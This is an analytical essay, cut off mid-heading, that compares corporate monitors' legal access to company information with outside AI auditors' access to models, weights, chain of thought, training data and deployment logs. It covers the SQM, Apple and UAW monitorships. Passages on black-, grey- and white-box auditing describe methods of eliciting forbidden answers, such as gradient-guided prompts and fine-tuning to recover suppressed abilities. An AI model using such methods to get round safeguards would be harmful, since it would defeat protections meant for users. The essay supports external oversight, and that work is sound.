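# Corporate monitors' access to company information as a precedent for AI auditors' access to models, training data and logs

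## What corporate monitors and AI auditors are, and what each may ask to see

A corporate monitor is an independent outsider who enters a company under a legal settlement, then checks and reports on whether the company is complying with the law. An AI auditor is an independent outsider who uses non-public information to check an AI developer's claims about its systems and practices. Corporate monitoring is well established in the United States, where the Department of Justice has had written guidance on monitors since at least 2008. AI auditing is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of January 2026, only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government bodies did similar work.

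### Why settlements install monitors

When prosecutors settle with a company that has, for example, bribed foreign officials, they have to rely on the promises of a company that failed to police itself. Root (2014), in *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship*, gives two reasons for appointing a monitor. The monitor provides extra assurance that an untrustworthy company will obey the law from now on, and appointing one shifts the cost of enforcement from the public to the company.

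The monitor, usually a lawyer with a large staff, tries to work out what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. The monitor interviews employees, studies how the business runs and recommends changes. Monitors typically have to report any new offences they come across, though finding them isn't the purpose of the job. The agreement with the company can also limit the monitor's work. In 2013 the French oil company Total agreed to pay $245.2 million and take a monitor for three years, after making unlawful payments to win oil contracts in Iran. The monitor was to rely as far as possible on documents that Total provided, and was not expected to review every business line.

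The company pays for all this and also proposes candidates for monitor. Under *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), which sets the procedure for the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the company names three to five candidates and marks its first choice. Prosecutors interview them, can ask for other names, and recommend one to a standing committee. Each candidate certifies that they have had no ties to the company for two years, and the company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. Hourly rates are capped, prosecutors approve a cost estimate before each phase of the review, and the company, the monitor and the government meet at least twice a year. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) also provides for cases in which prosecutors only recommend a candidate and the court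 or its Probation Office chooses the monitor.

The monitor typically reports to both the government and the company, and there is some dispute about whose agent the monitor is. Under the department's 2008 guidance, the monitor is neither side's agent. Root thinks that companies and the public see the monitor as the government's agent anyway, and that the agreements encourage this view. Court-appointed monitors have a clearer position because they work for the judge. In 1981, for instance, a federal court in Texas that had found cruel and unusual punishment in the state's prisons appointed a special master, assisted by several monitors, to see that the prisons carried out its order.

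The Justice Department has lately been pulling back from monitorships. In his memo, Galeotti tells prosecutors that a company needs no monitor if its main regulator can do the job. Some monitorships ended early after the memo came out and others stayed in place, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in*. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced its first department-wide policy on corporate crime. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton explains in *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) that, under this policy, companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully will not have to take a monitor.

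### Who settles a dispute

The force of a monitor's request depends on the settlement behind it. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises for a set term. The agreement goes to a court, which has a small role. A non-prosecution agreement involves no charges and no court. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order and can then interpret and enforce.

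If a monitor under a consent decree asks for a file and the company replies that the settlement doesn't cover it, either side can go to the judge. The privilege chapter of Global Investigations Review's *The Guide to Monitorships* (2019) cites several cases in which parties asked a court to clarify an order. In one, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the insurer AIG jointly asked a court to confirm that an independent consultant's reports were meant to stay confidential.

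Judges have little say in how a deferred prosecution agreement is carried out. When a trial judge tried to supervise the bank HSBC's agreement, an appeals court reversed, holding that courts have no "freestanding supervisory power" over how the parties carry out such a deal. Enforcement is therefore left to the prosecutors. They can still pursue the charges, so a company that refuses a monitor has to worry about how they will view the refusal.

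### Privilege, work product and waiver

Even a monitor who can readily turn to a judge will not see everything. Settlements usually promise access only to records that are not privileged, and privilege covers much of what lawyers write.

Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. If a sales manager emails the company's lawyer to ask whether a payment to a customs broker is legal, the company can withhold the email. (The privilege doesn't cover the payment itself, or the ledger that records it.)

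Work-product protection is the right to withhold material prepared because of expected litigation. A typical example is the notes a company's lawyer takes while interviewing staff after a subpoena has arrived and a court case looks likely.

Waiver is the loss of a privilege or protection, usually by showing the material to an outsider. If the company gives those interview notes to its monitor, a shareholder suing the company can argue that it has given up the right to withhold them from anyone else.

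It is well established that no attorney-client privilege exists between a monitor and the company, and the Global Investigations Review guide notes that virtually every recent settlement states this. Work-product protection rarely covers the monitor's own papers either, because the monitor normally arrives after the threat of litigation has passed. Courts have ruled inconsistently on people in similar roles. In 1979, a federal court in Georgia ordered a special counsel who had investigated a company under a settlement to testify and produce documents. Two years later, a federal court in Texas refused to let shareholders have a similar officer's work, and recognised a new privilege to justify the refusal.

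So a company can have a real reason to withhold a document from the monitor even if it doesn't object to the monitor reading it. One possible remedy is a Rule 502(d) order, in which a US federal court declares that disclosure connected with a case before it does not waive privilege. The guide called this remedy untested for monitorships under deferred prosecution agreements, and under a non-prosecution agreement there is no case before a court. Root would go further and have legislation protect communications among the monitor, the company and the government, but concedes that this might make monitors less independent and shield misconduct. Root worries that employees now hesitate to volunteer information to a monitor because the monitor owes the company no confidentiality.

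### What there is to see in an AI system

An AI auditor might ask for some things that are familiar to any monitor, such as the board minutes, incident reports, approval emails and staff interviews listed in Brundage and colleagues' paper. The auditor might also ask for access to the model, which would be unfamiliar to a monitor.

A large language model takes in text and predicts the next piece of text. Its *weights* are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. When someone types a question, the model combines the weights with the input through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, which depend on the question, are its *activations*. An auditor would learn almost nothing from reading the weights or activations directly, and has to run further computations on them.

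At the end of the arithmetic, each candidate for the next piece of text has a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the scores $z$ into *output probabilities*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three candidates that score 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. An ordinary user sees only the chosen candidate, but someone who could see the probabilities would also know if, say, the opening words of a dangerous answer had come second at 24%.

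*Gradients* measure how much a quantity would change in response to a tiny change in each weight, or in each number that represents the input. Developers use them in training to find which way to adjust the weights. An auditor can use them to find changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can reveal abilities and risks that the final answer doesn't show, but developers do not always let outsiders see it.

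Developers also put other components around the model. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. *Safety filters* are separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, with few or no safety measures, so that testers can find out what the model can do when it isn't refusing.

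The last items are records. *Training data* is the material the model learned from, and *deployment logs* record what users asked the model and what it answered or did. Of all the items here, only the logs show how people actually use the system, but they also contain a lot of those people's private information.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into kinds by what the auditor can do, using some terms from software testing.

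With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The auditor can run a set of test questions, write trick prompts by hand, or have a program try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that work. But the auditor can't examine the system's parts separately. If the system rejects a request for a nerve agent recipe, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, and so can't tell what would happen if someone bypassed the filter.

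*Grey-box access* adds some internal quantities, such as output probabilities or some activations. An auditor trying to elicit a forbidden answer can then see when rewording the prompt has made that answer more probable, even if it hasn't appeared yet, and keep going in that direction.

*White-box access* lets the auditor inspect and run computations on the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Gradients allow much more direct attacks. The auditor can also alter activations midway through a computation, or try to trace which internal parts produce a given behaviour. Fine-tuning can bring out a harmful ability that the developer's safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs this kind of access. They also describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run all these procedures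 through an interface but can't copy the weights. Developers would presumably find that easier to accept, since anyone who can copy the weights can take the model.

*Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. An auditor can use it to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, or to find what the developer's own testers missed and design new tests for it. It is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An auditor could have every internal document but be unable to query the model, or have full use of the weights without knowing how the model was trained.

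Other writers define these categories slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues class access to the chain of thought as grey-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat it as something black-box evaluators sometimes get too. Casper and Charnock class custom fine-tuning as white-box, but Brundage and colleagues list it as outside-the-box. An itemised list of what the auditor had access to is more useful to readers of an audit report than the label.

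Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access, which seems right, since auditors might well learn less from a week of white-box access than from a month of shallower access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

No settlement required those evaluations. In January 2026, developers still decided whether to give evaluators access to frontier models, and the two sides negotiated confidential contracts case by case. Brundage and colleagues knew of outside evaluators who had received some internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only models and, in one case, a staff interview. Evaluators rarely if ever got training data or model internals.

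Corporate monitors and AI auditors both depend on the party they inspect for their evidence. A monitor reads documents the company hands over and interviews its employees. An AI auditor tests whatever model the developer's servers supply, and some providers have switched to a weaker model under heavy load, or updated the model partway through a test, without telling the evaluators. Companies, prosecutors and judges have worked out rules for what a monitor can demand, which grounds for refusal count and who settles disputes. Do those rules fit AI auditors?

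## The standard access clause, and Apple's dispute over its reach

Justice Department agreements give monitors access to company information on fairly standard terms. As prosecutors gained experience, they settled on common wording for many provisions and dropped some early demands, such as making companies waive privilege, according to Gibson Dunn's *2018 Mid-Year Update on Corporate Non-Prosecution Agreements and Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2018). One example is the Department of Justice's (2017) deferred prosecution agreement with SQM, a Chilean chemicals and mining company that had paid vendors connected to politicians, mostly for no services, and had falsely recorded some of the payments. SQM accepted a penalty of about $15.5 million and a monitor for at least two years.

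### What the monitor may demand

The *mandate* of SQM's monitor was to judge how well the company's accounting controls, record-keeping and anti-corruption policies worked, and whether the board and senior managers were committed to them. SQM only had to provide what fell within that mandate.

Within the mandate, SQM had to give access to all the information, documents, records, facilities and employees that the monitor reasonably requested. It only had to use its best efforts to provide access to former employees, vendors, agents and consultants. The distinction makes sense, since a company can tell its accountant to attend an interview but can't make a retired accountant do so. An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same best-efforts standard for outside contractors who label its training data.

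The monitor could read documents, watch procedures at sample sites, interview people and test the compliance programme. These are ordinary methods for a monitor. Gibson Dunn's *Compliance Monitors* (2021), a set of slides for companies, also lists document inspection, on-site observation and meetings. Watching and testing can reveal things that documents don't. In 2014 SQM's internal audit flagged six high-risk vendors and the board received a summary of its report, yet the improper payments continued for another six months. A monitor who followed a few invoices through the accounts department would have had a better chance of noticing that the controls weren't working than one who read only the audit report.

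Like Total's monitor, SQM's monitor didn't have to review every part of the business and had to rely mainly on company documents to understand the original offences. The monitor could also use SQM's own audits and studies if they seemed good enough.

Before each review, the monitor wrote a work plan that included a request for documents. SQM and the Justice Department's Fraud Section, which had negotiated the agreement, could comment on the plan. If SQM and the monitor disagreed about it, the Fraud Section decided.

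### When the company withholds something

The agreement included the usual statement that no attorney-client relationship existed between SQM and the monitor, so SQM risked waiving privilege if it showed the monitor a privileged memo. The agreement therefore let SQM seek to withhold material that privilege or work-product protection might cover. SQM could also seek to withhold material if it reasonably believed that disclosure would break an applicable law. This ground matters most to companies with records abroad, such as HSBC and Volkswagen.

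Commercial secrecy was not one of the grounds for withholding information. *Monitoring the Monitor* (2018), published by Inside Government Contracts, notes that companies often have little leverage to keep sensitive but unprivileged information from a monitor. It advises them to assume that outsiders will try to obtain anything they share, citing a freedom-of-information ruling about Siemens's monitorship. SQM's agreement kept the monitor's reports non-public, but the Fraud Section could disclose them if it decided that its duties called for it. An AI developer bound by the same terms couldn't withhold training data simply because it was a trade secret, though it could argue that a particular request was unreasonable.

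If SQM wanted to withhold something, it first had to work with the monitor to resolve the matter to the monitor's satisfaction. If that failed, the monitor could require SQM to send written notice to the monitor and the Fraud Section, describing the material in general terms and stating the legal basis for withholding it. The Fraud Section "may then consider whether to make a further request" for access.

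The procedure ends there, and nobody has to decide who is right. The Fraud Section has no deadline and doesn't have to reply. If it asks again, the company can give the same answer. The same attachment has the Fraud Section decide disputes about work plans, so its drafters could have named someone to settle these disputes too. They may have chosen not to because prosecutors had stopped demanding privilege waivers, and a power to overrule privilege claims would have come close to reviving those demands.

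A company still has reasons to limit what it withholds. If SQM withheld necessary information without apparent just cause, its monitor had to tell the Fraud Section immediately and discuss the matter in the monitor's reports. Near the end of the term, the monitor would certify the compliance programme only if it was well designed and working. If the Fraud Section concluded that SQM hadn't met its obligations, the monitorship would run for another year.

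Prosecutors sometimes act when a monitorship goes badly. In January 2020 the department said that Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company with a monitor under a plea agreement, had failed to "fulfill the monitorship obligations", as the law firm Willkie (2020) reported. The plea agreement then continued past its original term. However, the department also faulted Odebrecht's compliance programme, so the case doesn't show how prosecutors would respond if a company's only failure was refusing access.

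### An invented example

Suppose Norvale, an invented chemicals company, has a monitor under an agreement like SQM's. Its payment software is meant to block payments to any vendor without a signed contract, but the block fails for two months and Norvale pays 40 invoices it should have stopped. Its general counsel hires an outside lawyer, who interviews the accounts team and writes a memo on what went wrong and whether prosecutors might bring charges. The monitor hears about the memo in an interview and asks for it.

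The request is within the mandate because the memo concerns an accounting control. Norvale replies that the memo is privileged, and that work-product protection also covers it because the lawyer was preparing for a possible prosecution. Norvale must still hand over the invoices, payment records and software settings, and the monitor can interview the accounts team. Norvale offers a two-page summary of the facts, which will end the dispute if the monitor finds it sufficient.

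But suppose the summary leaves out when managers learned of the failure. The monitor asks for written notice. Norvale writes to the monitor and the Fraud Section that it is withholding a memo from outside counsel about the payment control, citing privilege and work-product protection. The Fraud Section could ask for the memo, ask only for the missing dates, or do nothing. If it asks for the memo, Norvale can refuse again.

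The agreement gives the monitor no way to take the question to a judge. A judge did rule on privileged documents that the United Auto Workers union withheld from its monitor, but that settlement was a consent decree. Norvale's monitor can report the refusal if it seems unjustified. Even if the privilege claim is sound, the monitor may be unable to tell whether the control now works, and may therefore decline to certify the programme. Norvale must weigh the risk of another year of monitoring against the risk that giving the monitor the memo will let shareholders get it too.

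Norvale's obligations would have been different under other agreements. Toyota's 2014 agreement required a company that withheld a privileged document to use its best efforts to give the monitor the information in some other way. On those terms, Norvale would have had to make a real attempt to summarize the memo, including the missing dates if it could give them without giving up the privilege. Société Générale's 2018 agreement promised access only to non-privileged records. Under that agreement, Norvale could have refused outright to share the memo, and the only dispute would have been whether the memo was privileged.

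Toyota's wording looks like the best of these precedents for AI auditing. An AI auditor would usually want to know what a test found and when the developer learned of it, and would seldom need a lawyer's opinion about it.

### The Justice Department's worries about scope and cost

Companies also complain that monitors go beyond their mandates and run up large bills. A monitor who charges by the hour earns more from a longer or broader review.

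The Justice Department has shared this worry since its first general guidance on monitors. In 2008 Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against the cost and the effect on the company's operations, and to make the mandate no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of further misconduct. In 2010 Gary Grindler, then in the same post, added that an agreement should explain what role the department could play in disputes between the company and the monitor. SQM's agreement does explain this, although when documents are withheld the department may only repeat the request.

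Policy has since gone back and forth on how often to use monitors. In 2018 the head of the Criminal Division, Brian Benczkowski, told prosecutors to favour a monitor only when there was a clear need for one and a clear benefit relative to the cost. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, withdrew any earlier suggestion that monitors should be the exception. In his 2025 memo, Galeotti returned to the concern about cost. He capped fees and told prosecutors to tailor the monitor's mandate to the risk that the original misconduct will recur. The department-wide policy of March 2026 exempts companies that report themselves, so it will probably reduce the number of monitorships further.

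The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, adopted its own standards for monitors in 2015. Under these standards, too, the order or agreement should define the scope of the monitor's work.

### Apple and its monitor

A written mandate doesn't prevent disputes about what it means, as Apple's monitorship showed between 2013 and 2015. Apple's monitorship followed a trial, whereas the others discussed so far came from settlements. In July 2013, Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in Manhattan found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise e-book prices. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple then asked for a monitor to check for ten years that Apple was obeying the whole judgment.

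Cote (2014) later explained in *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al* that she would have preferred no monitor and had given Apple several chances to show that it didn't need one. Apple failed to convince her, so she appointed one for two years, with the much smaller job of assessing Apple's antitrust policies, procedures and training. To do this, the monitor could interview "any" Apple personnel, with their lawyers present, and copy "any" documents. If he came across evidence of a violation, he had to pass it to the plaintiffs and investigate no further.

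Apple could object to anything the monitor did by writing to the plaintiffs within ten days. If the two sides couldn't agree, the judge would decide, a final step that SQM's agreement lacked.

#### Thirteen hours and 303 pages

Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, on 16 October 2013. Six days later he met Apple's lawyers, asked for documents on antitrust compliance, and proposed short preliminary interviews with directors and senior executives in the week of 18 November. Apple's representatives answered that these people were very busy and that there was "a lot of anger" in the company about the case.

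Cote had ordered the monitor, Bromwich, to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple was still rewriting them. On 31 October Apple's outside lawyer formally objected to interviews with executives and directors before the 90 days were up, arguing that they would be premature and disruptive. Bromwich thought he needed that time to learn how the company worked. He wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the general counsel, and later to the whole board, to complain that he was getting neither documents nor interviews.

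He held his first two interviews, of an hour each, on 18 November, and received his first documents three days later. By the time of Cote's ruling in January, he had interviewed 11 people, seven of them lawyers, for a total of 13 hours. Apple had given him 303 pages of documents.

Apple and Bromwich also disagreed about his pay. He wanted $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and Apple offered $800. Cote's order left it to the plaintiffs to approve the rate.

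In December Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship while it appealed, and soon afterwards asked her to disqualify Bromwich. She refused both requests in January 2014. She thought the 90 days were meant to give Apple time to improve its policies, and that the monitor could work in the meantime. She also thought a monitor would be of little use if he could see only documents the company had vetted.

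#### The arguments on appeal

Apple's *Emergency Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2014) took the dispute to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Apple argued that Bromwich had gone far outside his mandate. He had asked to see people with no part in running the e-books business, such as designer Jony Ive and board member Al Gore, and he wanted to explore the company's "tone" and "culture". Apple also thought 13 hours understated the burden. Its staff spent hours preparing for each interview, because Bromwich had to give any evidence of violations to plaintiffs who were seeking hundreds of millions of dollars from Apple in related litigation.

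Apple argued that, under the Constitution's separation of powers, federal judges have only judicial power and so can't authorize an agent to run a broad investigation, which it regarded as an executive function. It relied on *Cobell v. Norton*, a 2003 case in which another appeals court struck down a monitorship of the Interior Department. Apple accepted that a company can agree to a more powerful monitor in a consent decree, but pointed out that it had never agreed to this one.

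Apple's last complaint was that Bromwich wasn't impartial. It objected that he had filed a declaration about his dealings with Apple alongside the plaintiffs' papers, and that his hourly fee gave him a reason to prolong the work. He had billed nearly $140,000 for his first two weeks, before Apple had produced a document or scheduled an interview.

The plaintiffs replied in the Department of Justice's *Opposition of Plaintiffs-Appellees to Apple's Emergency Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2014) that a monitor can't evaluate a compliance programme without reading documents and talking to people. Apple had objected, for instance, when Bromwich asked the chair of the board's audit committee about past compliance problems. They said he needed to know about them to judge whether the new programme would suit Apple. Only two of the 13 hours had been with a senior executive or a director.

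On the separation of powers, the plaintiffs replied that courts have long appointed people to supervise compliance with their orders. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of an administrator with much broader powers over a union's membership practices. The plaintiffs argued that *Cobell* was different because the monitor there had no court order to enforce and intruded on a government department. They also argued that Apple had raised the point too late and caused much of the trouble by not using the procedure for objections.

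The plaintiffs seem to have had the better argument about interviews and documents. Apple's point about consent is harder to dismiss, and it matters for AI auditors because their access also usually depends on what a developer has agreed to in a contract.

#### What the Second Circuit decided

In *United States of America v. Apple Inc* (2014), the Second Circuit refused in February to suspend the monitorship, but gave Apple much of what it wanted on scope. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had accepted a narrow reading of the mandate, and the judges adopted it. Bromwich could demand only documents relevant to judging Apple's compliance programmes and how Apple communicated them to its staff, and could interview people only on those subjects. He could not investigate whether staff were obeying the antitrust laws. In effect, "any documents" now meant any relevant documents, and there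 was still much room to dispute which documents were relevant.

Apple also appealed against Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich. The Second Circuit, in *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), upheld her decision but criticized Bromwich. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that filing the declaration with one party's brief was "the opposite of best practice". He was also troubled that Bromwich had tried to deal with executives and directors without Apple's outside lawyers. Bromwich's earlier monitorships had all come from settlements, and Jacobs thought Bromwich had expected Apple to be as submissive as those companies, even though it had never agreed to have him.

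Jacobs also criticized the fee arrangement, under which the plaintiffs, who had nominated Bromwich, approved the rate that Apple had to pay. He called it "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". But the hourly rate, by then $1,000, was no reason to disqualify Bromwich, since any replacement would also need to be paid. The judges didn't decide whether the original order exceeded Cote's powers, because they lacked jurisdiction to review that order in this appeal.

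Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the outcome but put much of the blame on Apple. He wrote that the company had largely ignored the procedure for objections and had saved up its grievances to present all at once. When Apple did bring a problem to Cote, she dealt with it promptly. For example, she confirmed that employees could have a lawyer present, and she sent the fee dispute to mediation, where the two sides apparently agreed on the lower rate.

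#### What the monitor still couldn't see

Apple continued to refuse some requests after the court narrowed the monitor's mandate. In the *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, Bromwich (2015) wrote that Apple sometimes claimed privilege and sometimes objected that a request was outside his duties.

One long dispute concerned a risk assessment, a review of where Apple was most likely to break antitrust law. Bromwich had recommended it, and Apple carried it out but wouldn't give him the conclusions. To avoid a stalemate, he agreed to accept information about how Apple had done the assessment and how it had changed the compliance programme. Apple then denied that it had offered specific information about the changes. Towards the end, he learned more from interviews with directors and executives, but he still couldn't judge whether Apple had fully followed his recommendation. Toyota's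 agreement called for this sort of compromise, but it worked badly here because he and Apple disagreed about what Apple had promised to provide.

Bromwich had a similar problem with Apple's new compliance procedures. He judged them well designed "at least on paper", but Apple had given him no information about whether or how it was using them. Apple thought this criticism misleading, because it had finished most of the procedures only near the end of the monitorship. Bromwich replied that Apple had had two years to write them. An AI auditor could have the same problem if a contract covered a developer's safety policies but not how the developer applied them. The auditor could read a rule requiring staff to follow up on dangerous requests, but could hardly tell whether they did without the deployment logs.

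Some of Apple's refusals are hard to explain as self-protection. Bromwich had trouble getting basic information about how Apple had handled antitrust questions when it planned its streaming service, Apple Music. What he eventually learned reflected well on the company. The directors and most of the executives he interviewed in the last week knew about the access problems but apparently didn't think it was their job to fix them.

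Even so, Bromwich found that the programme had become much stronger. Apple had begun with no formal antitrust compliance procedures and now had a full set. Its training had improved, and senior executives were paying more attention to antitrust risk. He left the court to decide how much the missing information should count against this progress.

Neither Apple nor the plaintiffs asked for an extension, and Cote (2015), in *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al*, let the monitorship end that October. She acknowledged that Bromwich had met difficulties at every stage, but said Apple had adopted the vast majority of his recommendations and "entirely revamped" its antitrust compliance programme.

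## The United Auto Workers' attempt to withhold privileged documents

Bromwich mostly worked around Apple's refusals, but Neil Barofsky, the monitor of the United Auto Workers (UAW), took the union's refusals to a judge. In December 2024 Judge David Lawson of the federal court in Detroit ordered the union to hand over nearly everything Barofsky had asked for, including confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

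### The decree and the 2024 investigations

The UAW represents more than 400,000 workers, many of them at American carmakers. In December 2020 the government sued the union, alleging that its leaders had embezzled more than $1.5 million and taken payments from Chrysler for going easy on the company in contract talks. More than a dozen people had already pleaded guilty to federal crimes. Lawson recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting in Part Monitor's Motion to Enforce Consent Decree*. The two sides had negotiated a consent decree before the suit began, and the court entered it in January 2021. That May the court appointed as monitor Barofsky, a New York lawyer who had co-edited the Global Investigations Review guide to monitorships.

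Barofsky has much more power than a monitor like SQM's. He oversees the union's elections and can bring disciplinary charges against its officers, though a separate official decides those charges. The decree leaves bargaining with employers to the union, unless he needs to step in to eliminate fraud, corruption or illegal conduct.

Between February and July 2024 Barofsky opened several investigations, two of them into a feud between the union's president, Shawn Fain, and its secretary-treasurer, Margaret Mock. Fain alleged that Mock had blocked valid expense claims and threatened to block more unless board members voted her way. Mock alleged that the board, at Fain's urging, had stripped her of responsibilities because she had complained about improper spending. A vice president, Rich Boyer, had lost control of negotiations with Stellantis, Chrysler's parent company, allegedly for refusing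 to back measures that would have benefited Fain and his family. Barofsky was also investigating whether a regional director had charged personal expenses to a union credit card.

The union found that each of Barofsky's requests matched between 10,000 and more than 100,000 electronic records. It agreed to produce most of them, but wanted its lawyers to read them first and remove anything privileged. The Detroit News' *UAW's court filing highlights tension with federal monitor* reported that, according to Barofsky, he had received about 2,600 of more than 116,000 records by 10 June. (A lawyer who reads 50 documents an hour would need more than a year of full-time work to read 116,000.) Barofsky told the court that the delay was "obstructing and interfering with" his work, according to ABC News' *Federal watchdog investigates UAW president Shawn Fain, accuses union of being uncooperative*.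 On 3 July the union asked the court to "clarify" the decree, and five days later Barofsky asked the court to enforce it.

### What each side argued

The union argued that it didn't have to give Barofsky any documents until he had charged someone. Paragraph 29 of the decree gives the monitor the authority of the union's president and board "to bring charges", and paragraph 37 lets him demand documents for use in a hearing. The union thought the decree called only for voluntary cooperation before that point. *Monitor's Eleventh Status Report* (Barofsky, 2025) quotes the passages of the union's motion that make this argument.

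Even after a charge, the union wanted to withhold some material under paragraph 55, which bars the monitor from attending or listening to meetings, or parts of meetings, that attorney-client privilege protects or that concern bargaining strategy. The union read the paragraph as protecting the information itself, wherever it appeared. This reading makes some sense, because if Barofsky has to leave the room when the union's lawyers speak, it seems odd that he can read an email the next morning describing what they said.

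The union also thought Barofsky was asking for far too much. He wanted files from 21 officials, staff and outside lawyers, selected with 50 search terms that included "picket sign" and "exception". The union's lawyer, Harold Gurewitz, called this "a takeover of the UAW's computer and email systems". He wrote that most of the documents had nothing to do with the investigation, but some were the union's most sensitive legal and bargaining papers. He also said the union had hired a law firm and a document-handling company for the review, and had by then provided about 70,000 documents. If that figure and Barofsky's 2,600 are comparable, the union provided nearly all of the documents in the three weeks after Barofsky complained to the court.

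Barofsky based his case mainly on paragraph 27, which gives him the powers of a person appointed under Rule 66 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 66 covers receivers, whom courts appoint to take over a troubled organisation and its property. Other courts had held that a receiver controls the organisation's privilege and can waive it. Barofsky argued that he likewise had the same legal position as the president and board, so the union couldn't assert its privilege against him. The government largely agreed with him.

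### How the judge read the decree

Lawson treated the decree as both a contract and a court order, and looked for the parties' intentions in its wording. He found the receiver argument "not particularly compelling". Rule 66 requires receivers to follow the courts' historical practice but gives them no specific powers. A receiver's powers come from the order of appointment, and the UAW was not in receivership anyway. So paragraph 27 only referred him back to the rest of the decree.

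Lawson relied on paragraphs 28 and 29, which give the monitor a duty to remove fraud and corruption and a share in the president's and board's authority to bring charges. The union's constitution lets the president and board investigate complaints of misconduct and collect the records they need. The union couldn't point to any rule that stopped them from seeing a record because it was privileged. Lawson concluded that the monitor had equal authority to investigate and could therefore see the records too.

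Lawson rejected the union's distinction between charges and investigations because he thought nobody can prepare a charge without first finding out whether there are grounds for one. Paragraph 37 makes the duty to produce documents absolute once a hearing begins, but he saw no reason to read it as a limit on what comes before the hearing.

#### The bankrupt broker's lawyer

Lawson also relied on *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. The commission was investigating a failed commodities broker and questioned its former lawyer, Gary Weintraub, who refused to answer some questions because the broker's privilege covered the answers. The broker's bankruptcy trustee then waived the privilege, and the Supreme Court held that the trustee could do so. The privilege belongs to the company, and its current managers normally decide whether to use it, but in a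 bankruptcy the trustee takes over most of their role.

The justices worried about what would happen if the old managers kept control. Privilege doesn't protect communications that plan a fraud, but an investigator has to show some evidence of fraud before a court will set the privilege aside. If the evidence is in the lawyers' files, the investigator may never be able to show it. Lawson saw the same danger at the UAW, where Barofsky was investigating the leaders of the organisation that wanted to screen the documents he would see.

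*Weintraub* fits the case less well than Lawson suggested, because the trustee had replaced the broker's management, whereas Barofsky had replaced nobody, as Lawson pointed out when he rejected the receiver argument. But Lawson gave Barofsky less power than the trustee had. The trustee could waive the privilege and let the regulators hear the lawyer's answers, while Barofsky could read the union's privileged documents but couldn't waive the privilege or freely pass them on.

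The ruling therefore depends a lot on the monitor's unusual share in the president's authority. SQM's monitor had no such share, and SQM's agreement let the company seek to withhold privileged material. An AI auditor's contract could still tie the auditor's access to that of a particular insider, such as the developer's head of safety testing. Such a clause would cover new kinds of test results and logs without listing them in advance.

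#### The narrow exception

Lawson read the exception for meetings narrowly. The union could withhold minutes and recordings of meetings about bargaining strategy or privileged conversations, because reading or hearing them is equivalent to attending the meeting. It had to review these promptly and give Barofsky a detailed list of anything it withheld or redacted. The exception did not cover emails, messages or letters that discussed such meetings. Barofsky might still get the minutes if he needed them to eliminate fraud or corruption. Lawson noted that betraying members in contract talks was one of the crimes that had led to the decree.

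This line is easy to apply, since a union can find its minutes without reading 116,000 records. It's also somewhat arbitrary, because a detailed email about a meeting can reveal more than the minutes do.

Lawson applied the main protection at the point of disclosure. Before disclosing anything that might plausibly be privileged, Barofsky had to give the union notice and a reasonable time to object. If it objected, he couldn't give the material to anyone, including the government, without a further court order. The lawyers therefore only have to argue about the documents the monitor wants to pass on, presumably a small fraction of those he reads. This approach could also suit an AI auditor who needs to search many sensitive records but expects to cite only a few.

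### Why the union could disclose without waiver

The union risked less by disclosing privileged documents than most companies do. In August 2021, the court had granted the union's unopposed request for a Rule 502(d) order, under which giving Barofsky privileged material or attorney work product would not waive protection "in this or any other federal or state proceeding". The union only had to tell him which material it considered protected.

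Suppose the union gives Barofsky a memo from its lawyers about an officer's expenses. A member later sues the union in a Michigan state court, asks for the memo, and argues that the union gave up its privilege by showing it to an outsider. The federal order binds the state judge, so the union can still withhold the memo. A confidentiality agreement between the union and Barofsky wouldn't have been enough, because under Rule 502(e) an agreement about the effect of disclosure in a federal proceeding binds only its parties, unless a court makes it part of an order.

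#### Selective waiver

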